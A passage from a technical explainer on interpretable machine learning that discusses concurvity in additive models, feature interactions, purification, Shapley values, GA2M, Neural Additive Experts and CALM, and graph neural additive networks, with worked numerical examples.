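Siems and colleagues proposed a remedy that works during training. They add $\lambda R_\perp$ to the prediction error, where

$$R_\perp = \frac{2}{p(p-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\mathrm{Corr}\big(f_i(X_i), f_j(X_j)\big)\right|$$

This is the average absolute correlation between pairs of terms, so it lies between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Siems and colleagues claim that zero correlation between all pairs of terms rules out concurvity. They prove that terms which vary and are mutually uncorrelated can't cancel each other. Requiring zero correlation excludes the thermometer slopes of 0.5 and −0.4, because those two terms are perfectly negatively correlated.

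But excluding cancellation doesn't make the split unique. If each term is drawn as an arrow whose length is its spread, two uncorrelated terms are arrows at right angles that must add up to a given total. Infinitely many pairs do this, because infinitely many right-angled triangles have the same longest side. When Siems and colleagues gave a NAM two identical features, the penalty pushed nearly all the credit onto one of them, with no reason to favor that one over the other.

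The penalty does make graphs tidier. Siems and colleagues trained 60 NAMs with it and 60 without on the California house prices. The penalty lowered $R_\perp$ from about 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the typical error by about 10%, from roughly $58,000 to $64,000. The terms for households and population, which were large and mostly cancelled out without the penalty, were both small with it. Importance scores generally varied less between runs. For correlated pairs such as latitude and longitude, though, the scores fell into two clusters, as one would expect if the importance went to one feature in some runs and to the other in the rest.

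Siems and colleagues also used the seven-feature data, where the right answer is known. They compared the concurvity penalty with an L1 penalty, a standard method that pushes weak terms towards zero. These are the importance scores in the best-fitting model of each kind:

| Feature | In the formula | No penalty | Concurvity penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | yes | 0.129 | 0.132 | 0.106 |
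| $X_2$ | no | 0.053 | 0.070 | 0.000 |
| $X_3$ | no | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| $X_4$ | no | 0.066 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| $X_5$ | yes | 0.043 | 0.088 | 0.037 |
| $X_6$ | yes | 0.097 | 0.125 | 0.147 |
| $X_7$ | no | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

Both penalties ranked the three correct features highest, as Siems and colleagues point out. But with the concurvity penalty, $X_2$ came close behind $X_5$, even though $X_2$ isn't in the formula. The L1 penalty separated the correct features from the others more clearly at about the same accuracy, and it left $R_\perp$ at 0.21, nearly the same as with no penalty. So low correlation between terms is not a reliable sign that the credit has gone to the right features.

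Zhang and colleagues offer a counterexample that raises a deeper problem. Their target is

$$\min(x_1, x_2) - 0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. As they increased the penalty, the two terms became less and less correlated but stayed dependent in a nonlinear way, as $x$ and $|x|$ are. A reader still couldn't tell what each feature contributes. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalising every kind of dependence, not just correlation.

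Rewriting the target suggests that the penalty's aim is the problem. The minimum of two numbers is half their sum minus half the gap between them, so the target equals $0.4x_1 + 0.4x_2 - 0.5|x_1 - x_2|$. The last term is an interaction, which no additive model can represent in full, but the two linear terms alone account for about 97% of the variance, so they are a good additive description. They have a correlation of 0.9 because the features do, so the penalty drives the model away from them.

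Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a general result of this kind. They study models that add a term for an image, such as a brain scan, to a term for known covariates, such as age. If a method makes the image term's average the same at every age, the term estimates only the part of the image's direct effect that age could not have predicted. If ageing changes the brain in ways that raise the risk of disease, the image term leaves out that part of the risk. Pfeuffer and colleagues count the concurvity penalty among the methods that change what the term estimates in this way. A fairness audit may need the remaining part rather than the full direct effect.

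### Correcting the split after training

Another approach leaves the predictions alone and standardises the terms afterwards. Splittgerber, Koenen and colleagues (2026), in *LiD-GLM*, do this for a model that combines a linear formula with a neural network:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i\,[x_i + \nu_i(x)]$$

The network's corrections $\nu_i$ can absorb part of a linear effect, so the coefficients $\beta_i$ may mean little on their own. After training, Splittgerber and colleagues find the part of the network's output that is a linear function of the features, subtract it from the network, and add it to the coefficients. This leaves the model's predictions unchanged. On fuel-consumption data for 385 cars, the coefficients varied far less across the 20 best models in each data split after this adjustment.

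This separates the linear part from the network, but not one feature from another. An ordinary linear model of the same cars gave coefficients of −2.46 for cylinders and −3.29 for horsepower. The corrected model gave −3.00 and −2.49, which reverses their order but leaves the total much the same. Engines with more cylinders tend to be more powerful, so the two models could well be splitting a shared effect differently between correlated features.

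### When more data helps

Correlation by itself does not make terms ambiguous if there is enough data. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that gives sufficient conditions for the terms to be unique. It assumes that the features lie within fixed limits and that the probability density stays above some positive minimum for every combination of values within them. Under an orthogonality constraint between larger and smaller groups of features, which for single features amounts to centring, the terms are then unique however strong the correlation. The two thermometers fail the density condition because they never disagree. If they sometimes disagreed, and every pair of readings within the limits had at least that minimum density, the terms would be identifiable in principle.

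How much data it takes in practice depends on the strength of the relationship. Pfeuffer and colleagues measure it by the maximal correlation $\rho$, the highest correlation that any function of one input can reach with any function of the other. Provided that the true relationship is additive and $\rho$ is below 1, they prove that

$$\text{squared error of a term} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\rho^2} \times \text{excess prediction error}$$

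Both errors are averages over the population, and the excess prediction error is the model's mean squared error minus the unavoidable noise. A model can predict well despite a large error in one term only if an error in the other term cancels it, and $\rho$ limits how well they can cancel. For unrelated inputs the factor is 1, so a model that predicts well must also have accurate terms. The factor rises to 5.3 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 50 at $\rho = 0.99$.

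In the seven-feature data, $X_5$ and $X_3^2$ have a correlation of about 0.986, which makes the factor in the bound at least 37. The full model's excess error was about 0.021, so the bound allows a squared error of almost 0.8 in the term for $X_5$. That is more than ten times the variance of the true term, so accurate predictions don't guarantee that the curve for $X_5$ is even roughly correct.

So far we have discussed concurvity in the population, which Pfeuffer and colleagues distinguish from concurvity in the sample. The second kind can arise even when the inputs are independent. Suppose a training set has 200 patients, no two with the same age or blood pressure. A network flexible enough to pass through any 200 points can learn a function of age that matches any given function of blood pressure for those patients. The training data then can't determine how to split the prediction between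 age and blood pressure, although the match would immediately fail on new patients. More data or less flexible curves can fix this, but no amount of data can fix perfect concurvity in the population.

Pfeuffer and colleagues' own method reduces flexibility by training the network on one part of the data, then refitting only its last layer, together with the covariates, on another part. They tested it on brain scans from the UK Biobank, resampling the training data so that age was a misleading predictor of heavy drinking. An ordinary network's AUROC fell from about 0.70 to 0.62 on balanced test data, and the refitted model recovered most of the loss. Adding age as an input and training everything together did not separate the effect of age from that of the scan.

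An easy check is to fit the model in several ways and compare the curves. In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) did this on the California house prices with four methods, including a NAM and an ensemble of boosted trees. The curves agreed where data were plentiful and diverged in the sparse tails. Di Cecco concludes that if two methods give different curves where data are dense, at least one of them has not finished training. Agreement is harder to interpret. Di Cecco warns that for strongly correlated features, such as the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms (correlation above 0.8), the methods may agree partly because they are all biased towards smooth curves.

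### Showing many good models

If the data support many models, an analyst can show more than one. The set of all models nearly as good as the best is called the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives 1–3% in accuracy as a typical tolerance for "nearly as good".

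*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how to approximate this set for additive models whose curves are step functions. Once the positions of the steps are fixed, the loss is bowl-shaped, and the models below a given loss fill a region that resembles an ellipsoid. Its long axes are the directions in which credit can move between features with little increase in loss. From the ellipsoid, a program can calculate each feature's lowest and highest importance across the good models. A high minimum shows that the feature matters in all of them, and a low maximum shows that it matters in none.

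Users can also search the set, for example by asking for a good model in which risk never falls with age, or by redrawing a curve and having the program find a nearby model that still predicts well. Zhang and colleagues think giving experts a range of solutions this way is currently the best compromise.

Each of the two thermometers has a minimum importance of zero, because the other can always replace it. Someone who looked at each importance range separately might therefore drop both and lose the temperature information.

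### Which uses need unique terms

Some uses don't need unique terms. A bank that wants to check how its model reached a particular score can read the terms directly, since they are the actual calculation. An auditor can do the same to look for a dangerous pattern in a model already in use, like the negative asthma term. Zhang and colleagues add that automated decisions mainly require predictable behaviour. A rule that always picks the same terms may be enough for that, even if the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

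But claims about the world, such as a ranking of risk factors or a conclusion that a feature has no effect, require that other good models give the same result. Comparing the curves of two hospitals, or of one hospital in different years, requires this too, because a difference might only reflect how each model happened to divide credit among the features.

Concurvity also matters when editing a model, though less obviously. The terms for correlated features may capture part of the effect of race, and setting the race term to zero leaves that part in the model.

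The split can matter even when a model is used only for prediction, if the relationships between features change. Suppose the first thermometer starts to read two degrees too high. With slopes of 0.1 and 0, the score rises by 0.2, which multiplies the odds of death by 1.2. With slopes of 0.5 and −0.4, the score rises by 1.0, which multiplies the odds by 2.7, although the two models were indistinguishable on the original data.

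The sum of two features' terms is often well determined even when the split between them is ambiguous. Di Cecco notes that this is true of correlated features for the combinations that occur in the data. In all three thermometer models, the two terms together add 0.1 per degree, and an analyst can report that figure without deciding how to divide it between the thermometers.

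## Interactions between features and the division of credit

In the thermometer example, the predictions were right and only the split between the terms was in doubt. When features interact, an additive model's predictions can be wrong too. Other models can represent joint effects, but then someone has to decide how to divide the credit for them among the features.

### A pattern no sum can represent

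A staircase lamp has two switches, one on each floor. Each switch is down (0) or up (1), and the lamp is on when exactly one is up. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or.

Suppose an additive model predicts "on" whenever its score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which can absorb any intercept. Let the first switch's term be $a$ when the switch is down and $b$ when it is up, and let the second switch's term be $c$ or $d$. To be right in all four cases, the model needs

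$$a+c<\tau, \qquad b+c>\tau, \qquad a+d>\tau, \qquad b+d<\tau$$

Adding the first and last inequalities gives $a+b+c+d<2\tau$. Adding the middle two gives $a+b+c+d>2\tau$. These can't both be true, so no additive model gets all four cases right.

*Graph Mixing Additive Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Zerio et al., 2025) gives this proof for a graph with a single node, where GNAN is an ordinary additive model. The proof assumes nothing about the shape functions, so bigger networks wouldn't help. A sigmoid wouldn't help either, since it keeps scores in the same order. But a network that receives both features together can learn $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0.

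An additive model trained on the lamp still produces curves. Training minimizes the average error on the data, so the model can at most learn the best additive approximation to the pattern. If the four combinations are equally common, that approximation is a constant 50%, and both curves are flat. The plots describe the model's calculation exactly, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that the switches don't affect the lamp. The best approximation depends on which combinations occur and how often. If the data contained no case with both switches up, for example, $x_1+x_2$ would fit perfectly and both curves would rise.

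Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, show the same problem with a continuous feature. Apart from noise, the outcome in their simulated data is $x_1-\tfrac12+\sin(4\pi x_1)$ for half the cases and $x_1-\tfrac12-\sin(4\pi x_1)$ for the other half, depending on a second feature. A NAM learned a nearly straight line for $x_1$, which is the average of the two curves and describes neither group.

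### Main effects and interactions

The functional ANOVA decomposition (ANOVA is short for analysis of variance) makes precise what an additive model leaves out. It writes any function $F$ as a sum of terms for larger and larger groups of features. With three features, the sum is

$$F = f_0 + \underbrace{f_1 + f_2 + f_3}_{\text{single features}} + \underbrace{f_{12} + f_{13} + f_{23}}_{\text{pairs}} + f_{123}$$

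Here, for example, $f_{12}$ depends only on $x_1$ and $x_2$. The single-feature terms are the main effects, and the terms for two or more features are the interactions. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) points out that an additive model in the sense of Hastie and Tibshirani is the special case with only main effects.

If the features are independent, every term can be computed from averages of $F$. The constant $f_0$ is the average of $F$ over a reference distribution. The main effect $f_i(x_i)$ is the average of $F$ with $x_i$ held fixed, minus $f_0$. The term for a pair of features is the average with both held fixed, minus the constant and the two main effects. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of $F$. The additive approximation with the smallest squared error is therefore the constant plus the main effects, and its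 error is the variance of the interactions.

Ferrere and colleagues note that when features are dependent, the terms are only "hierarchically orthogonal". A pair's term is uncorrelated with any function of either feature alone, but it may correlate with a third feature, which an additive model can use as a stand-in for the pair. For example, including body-mass index would let an additive model capture much of the joint effect of height and weight.

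Interactions that look different may differ only in sign. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) compares the logical functions AND (1 if both features are 1) and OR (1 if at least one is). When the four combinations are equally common, the two functions have identical main effects: each feature contributes −0.25 when it is 0 and +0.25 when it is 1. The interaction adds 0.25 to AND when the features are equal and subtracts 0.25 when they differ, and it does the reverse for OR. Exclusive-or (1 if exactly one feature is 1) has no main effects, and its interaction is twice as large. An additive model can therefore capture two-thirds of the variance of AND or OR, but none of the variance of exclusive-or.

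### The product of two features

The division into main effects and interactions depends on the reference distribution, and the function $f = x_1x_2$ shows how much. If the features are independent with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the decomposition is

$$x_1x_2 = \mu_1\mu_2 + \mu_2(x_1-\mu_1) + \mu_1(x_2-\mu_2) + (x_1-\mu_1)(x_2-\mu_2)$$

Suppose first that both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Their means are zero, so the first three terms vanish and the whole function is an interaction. Now suppose that they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their means are ½, and most of the function turns into main effects. For the case $x_1=0.8$, $x_2=0.6$, where $f=0.48$, the terms are:

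| Range of both features | Constant | Effect of $x_1$ | Effect of $x_2$ | Interaction | Interaction's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 100% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 14% |

The function and the case are the same in both rows, but an additive model would explain none of the variance in the first population and 86% in the second. A claim that two features interact strongly is therefore incomplete unless the population is specified.

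A claim about an interaction also has to specify a scale. Lengerich and colleagues point out that for positive features the logarithm of the product $x_1 x_2$ is $\log x_1 + \log x_2$, which has no interaction. Similarly, the two risk factors in the earlier hypothetical hospital model added up exactly in log-odds but not in probabilities.

### Purification

A model with terms for pairs won't necessarily learn this decomposition by itself. The function $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$, which had two different-looking decompositions in the previous section, also equals $(x_1+1)(x_2+1)-1$, which seems to have no main effects.

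Purification moves every main effect hidden in a pair's term into the terms for the single features. The algorithm of Lengerich and colleagues works on models whose terms are tables of numbers, as they are for models built from decision trees. It subtracts each row's average from the pair's table and adds it to the first feature's term, then does the same with the columns and the second feature. Here is what happens to a model that stores AND entirely in its pairwise table, with equal weights for the four combinations:

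| Pair's table | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After moving row averages to $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| After moving column averages to $x_2$ | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The last row is the pure interaction. The final step is to centre the single-feature terms, and the predictions stay the same throughout. With unequal weights, correcting the columns can undo the correction to the rows, so the algorithm repeats both corrections. Lengerich and colleagues prove that the amount still to move shrinks at least as fast as if it halved at every step.

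Purification can change the plots substantially. In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, the unpurified heatmap for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, because it included the general effects of being at the latitude or longitude of Los Angeles and San Francisco. Purification fixed this. In models that imitated COMPAS, many of the boosted trees' unpurified terms had the opposite sign to the same terms in other additive models. The purified terms agreed with the other models much better.

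Purification needs a reference distribution. Lengerich and colleagues tried uniform weights, the frequencies in the training data, and a mixture of the two. On the COMPAS data, the choice considerably changed the strength of the main effects. Lengerich and colleagues argue for using the true distribution of the data, but an analyst can only estimate it, which is hard for rare combinations of features.

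### Equal shares: Shapley values

Purification leaves the interaction as a separate term. Shapley values, the rule behind SHAP, go further and divide everything among the features. Let $v(S)$ be the average prediction when the features in the set $S$ have their actual values and the others vary over the reference distribution. With two features, the Shapley value of the first is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds after the second:

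$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

When the features in the product lie between 0 and 1, the case above has $v(\varnothing)=0.25$, $v(\{1\})=0.40$, $v(\{2\})=0.30$ and $v(\{1,2\})=0.48$. So $\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.15)+\tfrac12(0.18) = 0.165$, and similarly $\phi_2=0.065$. Each value is the feature's main effect (0.15 or 0.05) plus half of the interaction of 0.03. When the features lie between −1 and 1, the main effects are zero and each feature gets half of 0.48, or 0.24.

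Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that, in general, a feature's Shapley value is its main effect, plus half of every two-feature interaction it belongs to, a third of every three-feature interaction, and so on. Equal division is a convention, since the function $x_1x_2$ does not determine how much of the interaction belongs to each feature.

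The totals also don't show how much of a feature's credit came from interactions. Over the range −1 to 1, the additive function $0.3x_1+0.4x_2$ and the product $x_1x_2$ have the same Shapley values at $x_1=0.8$, $x_2=0.6$, namely 0.24 for each feature. But if $x_1$ changes to −0.8, the additive function falls to 0 and the product falls to −0.48. Someone who saw only the Shapley values couldn't tell which drop to expect. A feature can even have a Shapley value of zero while taking part in several interactions. In $x_1x_2 - x_1x_3$ with $x_2=x_3=0.6$, $x_1$'s shares of the two interactions cancel, but $x_1$ affects the output whenever $x_2$ and $x_3$ differ.

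Bordt and von Luxburg prove that when a model has no interactions, and so no shared credit to divide, the Shapley value of each feature is its centred term. SHAP then reproduces the curve that a NAM would plot. This holds however strongly the features depend on each other, provided that $v$ is computed with the missing features varying independently of the fixed ones. If $v$ instead uses the values that the missing features tend to have given the fixed ones, the result holds only for independent features. They tested the first choice of $v$ on an additive model of travel data, using a standard approximate algorithm, and the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

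For models with interactions, a plot of a feature's Shapley values against its own value is a cloud of points. For the product $x_1x_2$, with both features between −1 and 1, the Shapley value $\phi_1$ at $x_1=0.8$ ranges from −0.4 to +0.4, depending on $x_2$. Bordt and von Luxburg propose an extension of Shapley values that gives separate numbers to interactions of up to $n$ features. The cloud narrows as $n$ grows, but the explanation contains more numbers to read.

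### Pairwise models

Another way to keep a model readable is to allow only a few interactions. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) introduced the GA2M, an additive model with one extra term for each selected pair of features. A reader can inspect each pair's term as a heatmap. The pneumonia model with ten pairwise terms was a GA2M.

Choosing the pairs is difficult because even 100 features form 4,950 of them. Lou and colleagues first fit the single-feature terms and then look for pairs that explain the residuals, the errors that remain. Their ranking method, FAST, uses a crude model of each pair that cuts each feature's range in two, dividing the plane into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. FAST tries all positions of the two cuts and ranks the pair by the lowest squared error it finds. Tables of running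 totals make each trial fast to compute. Four quadrants are enough to detect an exclusive-or pattern, but a finer checkerboard would mostly average out within them.

Correlated features can make a pair seem to interact when it doesn't. In the function $\log(x_1^2x_3)+x_2x_3$, only $x_2$ and $x_3$ interact. But if $x_1$ is strongly correlated with $x_3$, then $x_1$ and $x_2$ may also seem to interact, and the program may select that pair first. Lou and colleagues expect the false term to shrink once the program adds the true pair and refits the model.

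Later models select pairs in other ways. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) lists several, including GAMI-Net, which considers a pair only if at least one of its features already has a main effect in the model. This rule would miss a pure exclusive-or, which has no main effects. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, skip selection and include all pairs, building each pair's surface from products of single-feature splines. They stopped at pairs because terms for three features required too much computation and brought no significant improvement in early experiments. *SCAN* does not need a list of candidate interactions or a limit on their size. It selects features much as the model of Kishimoto and colleagues does, by concentrating weights during training, but each of its building blocks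 can keep several features. It can therefore discover an interaction among four features, though such an interaction cannot be drawn as a heatmap.

Every term in a GA2M can still be plotted, and after purification each plot has a definite meaning relative to the reference distribution. However, a feature's effect can no longer be read from a single plot or summarized by a single number. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a GA2M that predicts hourly bike rentals, where the hour of the day has one curve and seven heatmaps. On working days, the predicted change between 8 and 10 am was mostly between −430 and −257 bikes, and finding it for a particular day requires combining all eight plots.

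### Neural Additive Experts

Xiong and colleagues keep one number per feature but let it depend on context. Their Neural Additive Expert (NAE) gives each feature several small predictors, or experts, four in their main experiments. Each expert looks only at its own feature and proposes a contribution. A gate, which sees all the features, then assigns the experts weights $r_{ik}$ that are never negative and add up to 1:

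$$o_i = \sum_{k} r_{ik}(x)\,g_{ik}(x_i), \qquad \text{score} = b_0 + \sum_i o_i$$

Here $g_{ik}(x_i)$ is the proposal of expert $k$ for feature $i$, and $o_i$ is the contribution the model actually uses.

Xiong and colleagues show that two experts are enough to represent a product. For features between −1 and 1, the experts for $x_1$ can output $2x_1$ and $-2x_1$, and the gate can give the first a weight of $\tfrac12+\tfrac{x_2}{4}$ and the second the remaining weight. In the case above, where $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.6$, the outputs are 1.6 and −1.6 and the weights are 0.65 and 0.35, so the contribution is 1.6 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.48, which equals $x_1x_2$.

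In this construction, $x_1$ gets all the credit. Swapping the roles of $x_1$ and $x_2$ would give the same predictions but assign all the credit to $x_2$. Xiong and colleagues call the model's explanations exact by construction, which is true of the calculation. But the contributions are no more unique than those of a GA2M before purification, and the training objective doesn't determine how the credit is divided.

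A penalty of strength $\lambda$ controls how far the model can depart from additivity. It punishes disagreement among a feature's experts. If they all propose the same contribution, the gate has no influence and the model is an ordinary additive one. Xiong and colleagues measure additivity as the share of the variance in a feature's contribution that the feature's own value explains, averaged over features. On the California house prices, they found:

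| Penalty $\lambda$ | Additivity | Error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

In the same experiments, a NAM had an error of 0.572, compared with 0.492 for a NAM with pairwise terms and 0.443 for XGBoost. The accurate versions of the NAE are far from additive. At the recommended setting of 0.1, a feature's own value explains only slightly more than half of the variance in its contribution.

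The NAE's plot for a feature is a band between its lowest and highest expert, with dots for the actual contributions. The weights can't take a contribution outside the band, so the bounds also hold for cases outside the training data. For longitudes between −120 and −119, the band is wide and most dots lie near the bottom. This suggests that location matters in some other way there, but the plot doesn't identify latitude as the reason. To identify it, Xiong and colleagues draw a separate plot that removes every other feature's influence on the gate. They count one plot per feature as a full explanation, but those plots don't show how the gate determines a contribution's position within the band.

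### Several curves for one feature

The conditionally additive local model (CALM) replaces the band with a few labelled curves. Each feature has its own small decision tree, which determines which curve applies based on the values of other features. In the bike-rental data, the hour has one curve for working days and one for days off. At 8 am, the working-day curve adds 246 bikes to the prediction, while the day-off curve subtracts 122.

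To find the conditions, CALM first trains a black-box model, XGBoost by default. For each feature, it measures how much the feature's effect on the black box's output varies from case to case, and searches for splits on other features that reduce this variation. It keeps only the trees that noticeably improve how well a sum of curves approximates the black box, then fits the curves to the original data. Because the conditions are derived from the black box, CALM can't find an interaction that the black box did not capture.

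Trees have at most two levels by default, so a feature has up to four curves, and each curve can depend on two other features. CALM can therefore fit some patterns that a GA2M can't. In a simulation where the shape of one feature's effect switched with the signs of two others, CALM explained 99% of the variance and the GA2M explained 71%. However, CALM can only approximate smooth interactions. For $x_1x_2$, with both features between −1 and 1, splitting the range of $x_2$ into two equal parts and fitting a line in $x_1$ to each captures 75% of the variance. Using four equal parts captures 94%.

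A CALM plot gives a feature's exact contribution in any given case but is less reliable for predicting what happens when the feature changes. In the bike model, the curve for temperature depends on whether the hour is before 7 am, so moving the hour from 6 to 7 also switches the temperature's curve. CALM marks this point on the hour's plot with a dotted line and gives the range of the hidden jump, here an increase of 36 to 334 bikes. Between dotted lines, the reader can read the change directly from the curve.

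*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* compares CALM with an ordinary additive model and a GA2M on 24 datasets, counting a difference only if it exceeds the variation between test folds. CALM beat the additive model on 11 datasets and tied on 13. Against the GA2M, it won on one, tied on 12 and lost on 11. CALM used about eight extra curves, while the GA2M used about 15 heatmaps. In a user study, 25 participants answered questions about the effect of the hour, getting 54% right with CALM's curves and 34% with the GA2M's plots. All participants saw the two models in the same order, so practice may explain some of the gap.

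CALM also has to decide which feature gets the credit for an interaction. It could show the interaction between the hour and the working day as two curves for the hour, or as several sets of values for the working day. It keeps whichever tree brings the sum closer to the black box and drops the other if it adds little. This choice was fairly stable. Refitting the model on five overlapping parts of each dataset gave the same tree structure all five times for 71% of features. But that figure includes features with no tree, and CALM considers a tree for only about half of the features.

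## How a graph neural additive network combines features and distance

On a graph, every node has its own value of each feature, and the effect of a value may depend on where in the graph it occurs. GNAN, the model of Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, accounts for location only through distance. It learns a shape function for each feature, as a neural additive model does, and one extra function that sets how much weight nodes get at each distance.

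### From features to a prediction

For a graph with $N$ nodes and $d$ features per node, GNAN first computes a representation of every node, which is a list of $d$ numbers. The number for feature $k$ at node $i$ is

$$[h_i]_k = \sum_{j=1}^{N} f_k(x_{jk}) \cdot \frac{\rho\big(1/(1+\ell_{ij})\big)}{n_i(\ell_{ij})}$$

Here $x_{jk}$ is the value of feature $k$ at node $j$, $\ell_{ij}$ is the distance between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $n_i(\ell)$ is the number of nodes at distance $\ell$ from node $i$. The shape functions $f_k$ and the distance function $\rho$ are small neural networks, trained together by backpropagation. The sum covers every node in the graph, including node $i$ itself and any nodes it has no path to.

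In a node task, the score of node $i$ is the sum of the numbers in its representation. In a graph task, the score is the sum over all the nodes:

$$s_i = \sum_{k=1}^{d} [h_i]_k, \qquad s_G = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, a sigmoid then turns the score into a probability, as before.

GNAN combines features and distance in one step. Message passing needs ten rounds to carry information across ten edges, and each node must compress information from a rapidly growing number of other nodes into a fixed-length vector. GNAN avoids this bottleneck because every node contributes directly to every other. The drawback is that no network processes two features together, or the features of two different nodes. The only joint effect in the model is the product of $\rho$ and $f_k$.

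### A path of three nodes

A node's feature term is the sum of its shape functions' outputs. Suppose three nodes in a row, A–B–C, have feature terms of 2, 0 and −1, and $\rho$ gives a weight of 1 at distance 0, 0.5 at distance 1 and 0.2 at distance 2.

| Node | From distance 0 | From distance 1 | From distance 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2 | 1.8 |
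| B | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × (2 − 1)/2 = 0.25 | no nodes | 0.25 |
| C | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | −0.6 |

Node B has two neighbours, so the model divides their combined term by two. For node classification, the sigmoid gives probabilities of 85.8% for A, 56.2% for B and 35.4% for C. For graph classification, the model adds the node scores to get 1.8 + 0.25 − 0.6 = 1.45, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 81.0%.

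B's own feature term is zero, so its total of 0.25 comes entirely from A and C. A node's total therefore can't be read as a measure of that node's own features.

### Why the distance function uses 1/(1+distance)

Raw distances have no upper limit, and a neural network can't take infinite ones as input. The formula $1/(1+\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the distance, solves both problems. It turns distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and an infinite distance into 0. A new graph may contain longer paths than any graph in the training data, but its transformed distances still fall between 0 and 1.

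The formula also spreads the distances unevenly. Distances 0 and 1 become 1 and 0.5, whereas distances 9 and 10 become 0.100 and 0.091. A smooth function can easily give a node and its neighbours very different weights, but it will tend to give all remote nodes similar weights, close to the weight for nodes with no path.

Since distances are whole numbers, $\rho$ is in effect a short table with one weight per distance. The plotted curve between 1/2 and 1 does not affect any prediction. Nothing in the model forces the weights to shrink with distance, or even to be positive, so any decline is learned from the data. *Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation* (2026) uses GNAN mainly to see how much estimates for one point in an electricity grid depend on nearby and on distant points.

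### Averaging nodes at the same distance

A paper in a citation network might have three neighbours and 5,000 papers at distance 4. In a plain sum, the 5,000 distant papers would outweigh the three neighbours. The model divides by $n_i(\ell)$ to average the terms at each distance, then multiplies the average by $\rho$. The plotted weight is therefore shared by all the nodes at that distance, and here each paper at distance 4 gets only 1/5,000 of it. In most graphs, the weight of a single node falls much faster with distance than the plotted curve does.

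Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tested what happens without this division. The loss became drastically larger, and the model needed more passes through the data to fit them. With the number of passes fixed at 1,000, accuracy fell. This is a good practical reason to divide, but it doesn't establish that averages suit these tasks better than sums, since longer training might have closed the gap. (The matrix version of the equation in their appendix leaves the division out, so anyone who programs GNAN from the appendix gets the undivided model. In the A–B–C example, the score would be 1.70 instead of 1.45.)

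Averaging also loses information about how many neighbours a node has. A node with one neighbour whose term is 2 receives the same amount from distance 1 as a node with a hundred such neighbours. In a node task, GNAN can't directly use that number unless someone supplies it as a feature. A graph score still reflects the size of the graph, because it is a sum over nodes.

Some graphs are indistinguishable even so. Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*, give a pair with six nodes each. In the first graph, edges join each of three nodes to each of the other three. The second is a triangular prism, which consists of two triangles with edges between matching corners. In both graphs, every node has three nodes at distance 1 and two at distance 2. Adding up the weights shows that every feature term enters the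 graph score with the same total weight,

$$3\cdot\tfrac13\,\rho\!\left(\tfrac12\right) + 2\cdot\tfrac12\,\rho\!\left(\tfrac13\right) + \rho(1) = \rho(1)+\rho\!\left(\tfrac12\right)+\rho\!\left(\tfrac13\right)$$

So if the six nodes of one graph have the same features as the six nodes of the other, in any arrangement, GNAN gives both graphs the same score, whatever functions it has learned. It therefore cannot be trained to detect triangles here, even though only the prism contains them.

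### The Mutagenicity model in two plots

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues use the Mutagenicity dataset as their main example. The task is to predict whether a molecule causes genetic mutations. According to Homberg, in *The Mutagenicity Dataset*, it has 4,337 molecules, of which 2,401 are mutagens. The average molecule has 30 atoms. The only node feature is the type of atom, encoded as 14 yes-or-no features, exactly one of which is 1 for each atom.

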